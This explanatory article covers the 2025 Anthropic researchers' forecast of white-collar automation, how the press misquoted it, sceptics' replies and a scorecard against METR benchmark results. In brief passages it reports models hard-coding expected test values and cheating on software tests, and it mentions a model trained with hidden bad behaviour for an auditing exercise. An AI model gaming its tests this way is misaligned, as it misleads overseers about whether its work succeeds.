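# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on white-collar automation and career advice (2025)

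## What did Douglas and Bricken predict, and why?

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken are researchers at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In May 2025 they forecast that within about five years AI would be able to take over white-collar work, meaning work done mainly at a desk or computer, such as programming, accounting, law and administration. They argued that this would happen even if AI research made no further progress. Douglas worked on scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Bricken worked on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model.

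The forecast comes from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel's series of long interviews. Douglas and Bricken had first appeared on it together in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (2024), when Douglas was still working on Google's Gemini models. Their second joint interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), came out on 22 May and lasts two hours and 24 minutes. Most of it is about training methods and interpretability. Douglas made the forecast about jobs in the last half hour, during a discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He said that countries should plan for it, and Patel asked him how. The career advice that followed was to build technical depth, pick problems worth solving with far more help than workers had before, and not let past training or habits decide what to try with AI.

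### A forecast and a stronger claim

Patel's transcript of *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* contains two claims that later accounts often merged. Douglas made the first, saying that in a "whole spectrum of crazy futures", the one "we're almost guaranteed to get" includes at least "a drop-in white collar worker at some point in the next five years". He called this "very likely in two" and "almost overdetermined in five". A drop-in worker is an AI system that a firm could assign a job as it would a new remote employee, without reorganizing its work around it.

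A few minutes later, Bricken said that "even if AI progress totally stalls", and even if you think the models are "really spiky" (very good at some things and poor at others), data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and easy to collect that "we should expect to see them automated within the next five years". He thought this would hold even if somebody had to spoon-feed every task to the model. Douglas agreed that "the current suite of algorithms" could already automate white-collar work, on the condition that developers had enough suitable data. He did not expect progress to stall.

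An "algorithm" here is a recipe for training. In Douglas's version of the stall, the laboratories stop inventing better recipes but keep collecting new data and training new models with the existing recipe. So the claim was not that the models of May 2025, left as they were, could do everyone's job. Neither man attached the two-year date to the claim.

The condition about data is harder to define. Patel asked whether it meant recordings of everything people do at work or practice tasks built for each job. Douglas answered "a continuous distribution of this stuff", and said that a developer who could "pre-train on every screen in America" could set very different tasks from one who had only the existing internet. That is a reasonable answer from an engineer, but it leaves "enough" undefined. If some profession still hadn't been automated in 2030, a defender of the claim could reply that there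 had not been enough data. The claim gets some content from its economic half, the prediction that firms will find the data worth paying for.

### Why code and mathematics came first

Douglas told Patel that the big change since their first interview was that reinforcement learning in language models "has finally worked". A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It gets feedback at every token, because the real text supplies the answer. In an older second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compared pairs of answers, and their preferences were used to train the model. Douglas thought this method was limited because people are rather bad judges of which answer is better and tend to favour long ones.

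Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automated check. The model attempts a problem, usually many times, and a program tests each attempt, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against a set of tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the sort of attempt that passed, and the process repeats on further problems. Douglas said that with the right feedback loop this gives "expert human reliability and performance", though he thought the conclusive demonstrations so far were basically in competitive programming and mathematics. Even there the check can fail, because models sometimes work out what value a test expects and write that value into the code.

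The method also requires the model to succeed sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. If the model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in a million, for example, a hundred attempts would give about a 0.01% chance of any reward. If *p* were one in a hundred, they would give a 63% chance. Pre-training raises the success rate enough for the method to work, which explains why the method arrived when it did. Douglas used this point when Patel asked why language models should be closer to general intelligence than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. In a two-player game somebody always wins, so there is always a reward. Real-world tasks don't guarantee one, and AlphaZero lacked the grasp of language and the world it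 would have needed to start earning rewards there.

Patel objected, citing a Tsinghua University paper in which a base model, given enough tries at a question, did as well as a model with reinforcement training. This suggests that the training only helps a model find sooner what it could already do. Douglas doubted that the experiments had used nearly as much computing power as went into the base models. He added that DeepMind's game-playing programs had gone beyond human knowledge by learning from reward alone. Their success shows that the method can teach something new, but not how much it can teach in accountancy, where work can be checked much less reliably than the result of a game of Go.

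AI advanced faster in programming than in other office work partly because code can be checked by compiling it and running tests. But Douglas also said that laboratories were short of people and time, and that researchers chose goals they personally respected. They were impressed by a model that could beat them in a mathematics competition, but not by one that could build a spreadsheet. On this account, other office work lagged largely because laboratories had put less effort into it.

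Douglas applied the same reasoning to computer-use agents, AI systems that operate ordinary software and websites by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Developers can turn a screen into tokens, and models can already pick out objects in an image and reason about difficult concepts. The only difference from coding that he could see was that computer use is "slightly harder to pose into these feedback loops". That difficulty matters because a drop-in worker must be able to use whatever software the firm runs. But this explanation can excuse almost any delay, and Douglas seems to have noticed that. He said weak computer use a year later would surprise him and lengthen his timeline, but he kept what he called an "escape patch" for the case in which everybody had stayed focused on programming.

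### Beyond tasks with a right answer

Most office work can't be checked against an answer key. When Patel asked for public evidence that the training carried over to other fields, Douglas pointed to an OpenAI paper on medical questions. Doctors had written marking criteria, such as whether a response mentioned a particular symptom or recommended a particular test. Models did very well by these criteria and were also good enough to do the marking. A developer can therefore turn a long written answer into a score and use it as a reward in training. Douglas's rule of thumb was that if an ordinary person could apply the criteria, a model probably can too. He was much less sure about work that takes expertise and taste to judge. He thought AI was more likely to contribute to a Nobel Prize than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more layers that someone can check.

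This is decent evidence that models can grade answers. But models have cheated on software tests, which is a reason to ask separately whether training on such grades produces a good doctor or a model that has learned to mention everything on the list.

If every task needed its own training, automating a general office worker would take a very long list of projects. Douglas expected that list to shrink as skills carried over from one task to another, because this had already happened with language models. In the days of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, people got the best results by giving a small model extra training on one narrow task. By GPT-4, in 2023, a single model trained on enough varied material generalised better than those specialists. He thought reinforcement learning was still at its GPT-2 stage in 2025 and would go the same way as the computing power behind it grew. His best example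 came from Bricken's work. Bricken had given a version of Claude the tools that interpretability researchers use, and it found the hidden bad behaviour that colleagues had deliberately trained into another model, although nobody had trained it for that job.

It is one example, from a field close to programming, and the rest of the argument is an analogy. Bricken was more guarded about the general habit of backing out of a wrong approach and trying another, saying that "right now, it's not generalizing incredibly well". Douglas's forecast of a drop-in worker within two years depends heavily on this improving. The two men did not think the no-progress claim depended on it, because they had a second argument, about money.

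### The cost of the data

Douglas said that collecting the data is "so trivially worthwhile" compared with the total salaries paid for white-collar work. He gave no sums, so the following figures are illustrative. If an occupation employs one million people at $80,000 a year, its wage bill is $80 billion. If $1 billion spent on training data lets AI do 5% of the work, that share is worth $4 billion a year, and the data pays for itself in three months.

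A developer can justify spending this much because it only has to train a model once, and can then run as many copies as it has computers for, whereas a firm that trains an employee gets only one trained employee. Patel made this point about copies earlier in the conversation. Spoon-feeding a model every task could therefore still be profitable.

This calculation ignores the cost of running the model and checking its work, and it assumes the developer keeps the whole saving. If customers keep three quarters of it, the payback time rises to a year, which most investors would still accept. Small occupations are a bigger problem. With 50,000 workers at the same salary, the wage bill is $4 billion, 5% of it is $200 million, and recovering $1 billion spent on data takes five years. So the argument is strong for bookkeepers and programmers but much weaker for the thousands of small specialisms,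 unless data gets cheaper or skills start to carry over between occupations.

The calculation also assumes that the data would be good enough to automate the work, so it shows only that a developer should be willing to try. Patel doubted that the data would be enough because, he argued, models do not improve on the job as people do. In May 2025, AI laboratories were also not yet treating data as the obvious thing to buy. Douglas said they spent far more on computing than on people to produce training material, though he expected the balance to shift.

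### The "pretty terrible decade"

Neither man presented these predictions as good news. Bricken cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard, such as adding large numbers, are easy for machines, while tasks people do without thinking, such as opening a door, are very hard for machines. The ability to move evolved over a long time, while the ability to do arithmetic had very little time to evolve. Bricken said that the paradox, taken to its extreme, leads to a future in which AI does all the thinking and people wearing earphones and smart glasses carry out its physical instructions as "human meat robots".

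Douglas thought the paradox "a little bit fake". He thought robots lag behind software mainly for lack of data. Programmers have left an enormous written record of their work online, but no comparable record exists of how people move through their day. If one did, he thought, robotics would be on track to be solved at the same rate as software engineering. He therefore expected the gap to be temporary, perhaps ten years long, but still called it "a pretty terrible decade". People would have lost their desk jobs, but the new medicines would not have arrived, because biology needs laboratory work and cells take time to grow. Houses and goods would not be cheap yet either, because building more of them takes robots. A decade or two later he expected the world to be "fantastic", provided governments had the right policies in place. In the meantime, he wanted governments to measure how well AI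 performs the tasks that make up their economies, share the proceeds widely, and invest in robotics and biology to shorten the bad period.

Patel was not convinced that this period would be bad for the average person. He replied that human physical work would complement AI labour, and wages might go up. A complement becomes more useful when something else is plentiful. For example, a technician who gets expert advice through an earpiece can repair more machines in a day, so her time is worth more. But former office workers would be looking for the same physical jobs, which would push wages down. Which effect is stronger depends on how many people move and how quickly, and nobody in the conversation estimated either.

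### How the claim changed in retelling

Two weeks after the episode came out, Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune in *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans*. Where the transcript has "a drop-in white collar worker", Fortune printed "a drop in white-collar workers". The two phrases sound almost the same, but the change turned a forecast that a certain kind of AI would exist into a forecast that fewer people would have office jobs. Douglas meant the AI, since he went on to discuss what a country should do if "we just get the white collar worker". Nolan also attached the no-progress condition to the whole "two to five years", though the article kept Douglas's proviso about data.

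Mousicos (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out White-Collar Jobs*, repeated the error on the technology site Tech.co the next day, and NDTV's *AI Startup Experts Warn Of 'Terrible Decade' Ahead* exaggerated it to a "big drop". The Marketing AI Institute kept "drop-in" and the argument from salaries, but told its readers "The models are already that good", which loses the distinction between a model and the method for training one. By March 2026, gentic.news was running a machine-written item that presented a very similar claim as a "finding" of "recent analysis", although the podcast remarks were two informed people reasoning aloud, with no study behind them.

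In between, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of their employer, Anthropic, had made headlines with a different prediction, this one about employment. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Fortune and Tech.co both set his forecast beside the researchers' remarks, which must have made the misquotation look natural.

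Neither man spoke the most widely shared version, which appears nowhere in the transcript. It begins "Even if AI progress completely stalls today" and claims that "the current systems are already capable of automating all white-collar jobs" within five years. It most resembles Bricken's remark about progress that "totally stalls" combined with Douglas's about the current suite of algorithms, but it replaces "algorithms" with "systems", adds "already capable" and omits the need for data. The word "all" is less of a distortion, since Bricken did speak of collecting data on "all of these different jobs". The sentence was in circulation by 7 June 2025, when Leslie (2025) quoted it in *5 Reasons There Won't Be an AI Jobs Apocalypse* and credited an unnamed Anthropic researcher. Who composed it is unclear. Mousicos had written of automating "all white-collar jobs" the day before, so someone may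 have mistaken a paraphrase for a quotation, but that is a guess.

People also cite a statement in which Douglas names 2027 or 2028, made about 20 minutes into an episode of Unsupervised Learning, the podcast of the investment firm Redpoint. Accounts treat it as a later restatement, but the two interviews probably took place within a few weeks of each other, because the Redpoint conversation is about how developers should start using Claude 4, which Anthropic released the day the Dwarkesh episode came out. According to one machine-made summary on the website tubegraph, he expected models "capable of automating any white-collar job" by 2027–2028 or by the end of the decade. A second summary there adds the words "near guaranteed". Neither is safe to quote as his exact wording, because both give the end of 2024 as the date by which coding agents would become highly competent, although the interview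 was about models released in 2025. It is also unclear whether "near guaranteed" applies to 2027–2028 or only to the end of the decade. If it applies only to the end of the decade, Douglas gave much the same odds in both interviews, since two years from May 2025 is 2027 and five years is 2030.

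## Why did sceptics disagree?

Eleven days after the episode, Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, quoted Bricken's version of the no-progress claim and rejected it. He guessed that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away, and he thought more data would not change this much. His estimate falls far short of the automation of all white-collar work, but it still allows for heavy job losses. In a country where half of all workers have desk jobs, losing a quarter of those jobs would put one worker in eight out of work.

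### Learning on the job

Patel's main reason was that models lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast. He asked language models to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him a passage at a time. These short, text-in, text-out tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might start no better. But his editors had become extremely good by noticing what he and the audience liked, whereas the model did not improve from one session to the next.

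Patel explained the problem by comparing it to teaching the saxophone. A child learns to play by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. A user who keeps rewriting a model's instructions is like that teacher.

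A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Training changes the weights, but developers freeze them before releasing the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, gives two reasons why developers don't keep training the model after that. New lessons tend to overwrite old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and malicious users could teach the model to be racist. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, the software is usually looking up notes from earlier chats.

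Models adapt within a session. Patel found that after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compresses long sessions into a summary. Afterwards, it would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

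Douglas and Bricken had heard a shorter version of this complaint during the episode. Bricken asked whether Patel was giving the models enough context and the right tools. Douglas told Patel that with a feedback loop built for the Dwarkesh Podcast, models would probably "get incredible at whatever you wanted them to do", but admitted that users had no way to build one. He also conceded there was no evidence that models could learn as quickly as people from the same amount of experience. He expected learning on the job to start appearing within a year or two, but that would be progress, so it can't support the no-progress claim.

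Leslie, who had worked in advertising for years, raised a related doubt about the data. He thought that experts can't put much of what they know into words and may not realise they know it. If so, they can't write it into a training set. A recording of every screen in America would show what an experienced lawyer did, but often not why she did it or what she decided wasn't worth doing.

### How far behind are the models?

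Like Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that AI would take over white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought machine and human learning differed only in degree. His best guess was that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models were worse than people at judging their own work, especially when training rewarded them for passing their own checks. They also learned less from each example, which researchers call poor sample efficiency, but they were improving at both.

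Greenblatt thought Patel's podcast tasks needed only some fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) and a little reinforcement learning. Nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He also thought Patel had generalised too far from podcasting. On programming tasks, models in mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were poor agents or got confused.

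If models differ from people only in how well they learn, scale might make up for the gap. Douglas had suggested that models could be a thousand times worse than people at learning and still gain enormously from wide deployment, because every copy's experience could go into the same model. This works well for skills that many workplaces share, but much less well for the tastes of one podcaster, who can only produce so many examples.

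Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, objected that Patel was comparing very unequal investments. A doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and in many other jobs a new employee costs more than she brings in for years. Few firms spend nearly as much adapting a model, and they are probably right not to while a better one is always a few months away. Mowshowitz pointed out that if progress stalled, the investment would quickly become more attractive. This is the best reply to Patel on the no-progress claim, because it explains why firms' results in 2025 could be a poor guide to their results once the models stopped changing.

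The comparison has a weakness, because most of a doctor's training is useful in any hospital, while Patel was worried about what a worker learns in one workplace. Mowshowitz also expected firms to build their work around what the models could do. Transformer quotes his view that models stuck at roughly their current level would still have "a transformational impact". That may be true, but an AI system is not a drop-in worker if a firm has to rebuild its work around it.

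They also disagreed about when continual learning would arrive. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this to current models, but seven years is a long time in AI, and GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on an earlier date.

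Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, put the even-odds date at the end of 2028. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers early that year and to speed up research so much that an advance that felt like it belonged in 2032 would come within months. In *AI 2027*, developers get by until then by retraining their models on records of real work, weekly at first and later daily. Kokotajlo's date depends on research accelerating, so it doesn't support a claim about what happens if research stops.

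Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found that kind of argument implausible. He doubted that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. This is not a strong objection, since an engineer can design an aircraft without being able to fly. Patel expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

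Anthropic's staff were more hopeful. Transformer reports that Douglas predicted a "satisfying" solution to continual learning in 2026. One new idea was Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025. In this design, some weights change quickly and others slowly, so that new learning does less damage to what the model already knows. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". The demonstration model had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When Patel asked Amodei in February 2026 whether continual learning was necessary at all, Amodei said he doubted it.

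### Why computer use might take longer

Patel's June essay also disputed how soon computer-use agents would be reliable enough to do work like his taxes. He thought such work would be harder to train for than mathematics or code. A model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and images of a screen take more computing power to process than text. In 200 hours of working time, a model would get 100 rewards from two-hour tasks but 12,000 from one-minute problems.

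Douglas and Bricken gave several answers to this in the episode. Bricken said that people practise the hard parts of a task separately, and that models could do the same once they were good enough at the basics. Douglas thought that developers could run many attempts at once, and that the cost of handling images was "not that bad". He also pointed out that long tasks can be easier to judge. For example, it is easy to see whether a website works and people like it. Mowshowitz made a similar argument in his reply to the essay, saying that a tax return consists of many small steps, such as finding a receipt or filling in a box, and that a developer can check and reward each of them.

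Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, had already explained why he distrusted this sort of argument in an April 2025 interview with Patel. Patel suggested that everything people do on a computer consists of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil answered that everything people do in the world consists of moving parts of the body, and that the hard part is putting the movements together. Checking each step of a tax return would not tell a developer whether the model had noticed that a whole category of income was missing.

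Patel also worried about data. The internet gave developers an enormous supply of free text, but there is no comparable record of people using software. He quoted Mechanize, in which he is an investor, comparing the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. He acknowledged that models might already have learned a lot about software from text, or might write their own practice programs. The lack of data is a reason to expect delay, but it is a weak objection to the no-progress claim, which assumes that somebody will pay to collect the data.

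His remaining worry was that simple ideas take a long time to get working. Training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds straightforward, but by his count o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, came out two years after GPT-4. Mowshowitz thought most of that time went on having the idea and committing to it, and that the work itself took about four months. Both men were guessing how hard the next idea would be.

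### AlphaZero and the limits of computing power

Erdil thought a drop-in AI worker able to do everything people do remotely would arrive around 2045. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. Both had previously worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI. Their caution is notable because, as founders of an automation company, they had a commercial reason to give earlier dates.

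Besiroglu suggested to Patel that today's language models might be missing something as large as what AlphaZero lacked. Someone could have called AlphaZero a small general intelligence and assumed that it only needed text and some context. That would not have worked, he said, because researchers had to rethink how they trained models. When Patel put this objection to Douglas, Douglas replied that AlphaZero had no way to start earning rewards on real-world tasks.

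This explains why AlphaZero did not develop into a system that could do office work, but it doesn't show that language models have everything they need to do it. Erdil's example was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could probably have given a stuck player decent advice on getting through Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but it was stuck there for 48 hours when it played.

The two founders also made an argument about computing power. By Besiroglu's count, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten factors of ten in about a decade, and roughly every three had brought one major new ability, first game-playing, then language, then reasoning. Limits on energy and chip production might leave room for three or four more factors of ten. At the old rate, that would yield about one more major ability, and he thought a drop-in worker might need several,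 including the ability to stay coherent over very long tasks. Patel wrote in his June essay that training computing power was growing more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, the remaining room would last five to seven years from 2025, so growth would have to slow by the early 2030s.

Douglas accepted most of this and told Patel that it was "this decade or bust". If AI did not succeed while computing power was still growing fast, the chance in any later year would be much lower. He was optimistic about this decade because developers had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning. Bricken added that efficiency was improving too. He said Anthropic could have retrained its Claude 3 Sonnet model nine months later for about $5 million, roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek had advertised as the cost of its own model.

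Besiroglu's count is the weak point in the argument because it rests on about three examples, and someone who divided up the abilities differently would get a different rate. The argument is also about the drop-in worker, whereas the no-progress claim relies on more data for existing methods, so a slowdown in computing power weakens that claim less.

### Work that only one firm does

The argument that training data would quickly pay for itself depended on a developer being able to spread the cost over a whole occupation. If a task is particular to one firm, which spends $100,000 a year on wages for it, then training a model to do it for $1 million would take ten years to pay back, even if running the model is free. Few firms would wait that long, and the task would probably change in the meantime. If 50 such firms had the same task and shared the bill, the training would pay for itself in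 about ten weeks.

So the no-progress claim depends on how much of each job is the same everywhere. In his December essay, Patel argued that people underestimate how much varies between workplaces. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel countered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently. Somebody would have to build a training process for this laboratory's slides, then another for its next small task, which would not be worth the effort. He thought people do a hundred things a day that need judgement learned on the job, and that these change daily, so a fixed set of trained skills could not automate even one job.

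Patel made an exception for common tools such as web browsers, where it makes sense to train a model once for everybody. But he thought the amount that laboratories were spending on practice tasks showed that they did not expect AGI soon. If models were about to learn on the job, there would be no point in paying experts to teach them Excel in advance, and if they weren't, AGI was not close. This argument has some force against people who expect AGI soon, but none against Bricken's claim, which did not depend on general intelligence.

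The macrophage example is a better objection to Bricken, but it depends on the price of adapting a model. An existing technique, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. If this kind of adaptation cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, the payback time in the example would fall from ten years to about five weeks. Teaching a model how one laboratory prepares slides sounds like a small change, but teaching it which client needs a phone call before bad news arrives by email probably isn't, because there are so few examples to train on. Neither side estimated how much office work is of each kind.

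### From capability to employment

The objections so far are all about what the models could not do, including Patel's, although he expressed his 25% as a share of employment. Many economists also argue that automating tasks need not eliminate jobs and that firms adopt new technology slowly. These objections could hold even if Douglas and Bricken were right about the technology.

A job usually contains more than its best-known task. Erdil pointed out to Patel that travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking hotels and flights, so software that can book a flight does not replace a travel agent. Automation can even increase employment in the trade it affects. In 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, an interview from the GPT-4 period, the economist gave the example of cash machines. They reduced the staff each bank branch needed, which made branches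 cheaper, so banks opened more and total branch employment rose. With made-up numbers, if each branch goes from 20 staff to 12 while the number of branches rises from 100 to 180, employment rises from 2,000 to 2,160. This only happens if customers want much more of the service when it gets cheaper, and if each branch still needs people. A true drop-in worker would threaten the second condition, because it could do the remaining tasks too.

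Webb's example of slow adoption was the telephone exchange. By his account, automatic switching was invented in 1892, but the number of human operators in the United States kept rising until 1920, and the last such job disappeared only around 1980. AT&T was a monopoly and could have automated at any time, but converting each exchange had a large fixed cost. Converting a city exchange replaced many operators, while converting a rural one might have replaced only one. A task that only one firm does is like the rural exchange, because automating it saves little relative to the fixed cost. Webb also said that electricity and computing each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual users.

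Patel dismissed this objection as "cope", an excuse for models that weren't good enough, although it would support his doubts about rapid change. He argued that firms hire skilled people all the time, and that an AI system with the same abilities would be easier to take on because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. He is right about a true drop-in worker, but his argument is weaker for the systems in the no-progress claim, which somebody has to train one task at a time and which would probably reach the small workplaces last. Regulation is also a problem for AI of any ability. Webb noted that doctors, lawyers and accountants are among the people most exposed to AI and among those with the most power to keep it out.

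Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, from early 2026, compares Amodei's prediction of 10–20% unemployment with one from Goldman Sachs, which expected a rise of about half a percentage point while workers adjusted. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist only around 5% of jobs within a decade. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, pointed out that AI systems keep improving quickly and that nobody knows how capable they will become. This makes any single past invention, such as electricity, a doubtful guide.

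Webb expected few dismissals even where jobs disappear, because a firm can stop hiring and wait for people to leave. Older workers would stay while younger ones went into other work. He thought mid-career workers in a town with one large employer would be hurt worst, since they often take a lasting pay cut of about 25% when it closes. His account is reassuring for the young only if they can find other work. Anton Korinek, another economist, told Transformer that intelligent machines might learn the new jobs faster than people could, leaving workers with "nothing to switch to".

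## How have the forecasts fared?

Early in the interview, Patel said he wished they had recorded predictions the year before, and Bricken told him to "hold us accountable". Douglas then made several forecasts for May 2026 and the end of 2026. Some were one-word answers to Patel's questions, and nobody said how often an agent had to succeed for a forecast to count as right, so filling in the last column of this table took some judgement.

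| What Douglas said | Due | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents will do nearly a day of a junior engineer's work, or "a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work" | May 2026 | By spring 2026 the best models succeeded about half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person 12 to 16 hours | Right on test tasks, doubtful on everyday work |
| Agents will apply three effects in a row in Photoshop | May 2026 | By September 2026 a leading agent could work in engineering and spreadsheet software | Probably right, reliability unproven |
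| Agents will have "totally solved" flight booking (Patel's words, which Douglas accepted) | May 2026 | In September 2026 a leading agent scored 72.6% on a broad test of computer use | Probably possible, but "totally solved" is hard to support |
| Timelines will lengthen if computer-use agents are not even weakly robust | May 2026 | Agents worked, but most people did not use them | Probably no reason to lengthen |
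| Agents will not do Patel's taxes with "a high degree of trust" | May 2026 | Four months later, a demonstration of an agent filling in a tax form | Probably right |
| Agents will reliably fill out company expense reports | End of 2026 | Demonstrations with forms and spreadsheets | Plausible, reliability unproven |
| Agents will flag what they are unsure of | End of 2026 | In one company's test, a new model stopped exceeding its instructions, which is a related skill | Unproven |
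| A drop-in worker is "very likely" | May 2027 | In late 2026, six models all fell short of one employer's standard | Not yet due |

### Software engineering

The most useful evidence on the software forecast comes from METR, an evaluation organisation. It pays skilled professionals to do a task, times them, and then has an AI agent attempt the same task, usually six times. Using results from over a hundred tasks, METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the horizon measures difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

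*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model in spring 2025, at around 110 minutes. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the longest measured horizon was about five hours by January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 soon raised it to about 12. On 8 May 2026, just before Douglas's forecast fell due, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

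Even the bottom of the range was slightly more than a working day, so Douglas was right on this measure. His weaker alternative, a couple of hours of competent work, was already almost true when he said it if succeeding half the time is enough, though he presumably meant something more dependable.

The exact numbers are uncertain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because it has few tasks that long and had to estimate the human time for some of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The speed of growth changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. That could reduce 16 hours to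 about seven, which is still close to a day's work.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This criticism has little bearing on the rise from two hours to 16 since spring 2025, because all of that growth was above the two-to-30-minute range.

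For its November report, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The earlier rise from 110 minutes to 16 hours fits that pace, at just over three doublings in about 11 months. The 16-hour and 27-hour figures can't be compared directly because the new tasks were different and harder, so the smaller increase between them doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed.

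Specialists found this hard to predict. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original guess, but this comparison is also loose because the tasks changed.

### Why a day-long task is not a day on the job

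METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's job. First, task length is based on how long the work takes people who are new to it, like a newly hired freelancer. Someone who knows the project would be much faster, so she does more in eight hours than an eight-hour test task requires. Second, nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Third, the tasks have clear instructions and are checked automatically, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of using an automatic test.

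An agent that succeeds half the time may also fail some tasks every time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, letting it try every task twice would raise its overall success rate only from 50% to 58%, because a second attempt doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, the rate would rise to 75%. A manager who gives such an agent a day's work needs to know which of these three kinds of task it is.

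METR had already looked beyond software in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which included self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. So a bookkeeper can't learn much about her own job from a 27-hour horizon in software.

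Results from inside the AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark forecasts and real use, even in technical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, he extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

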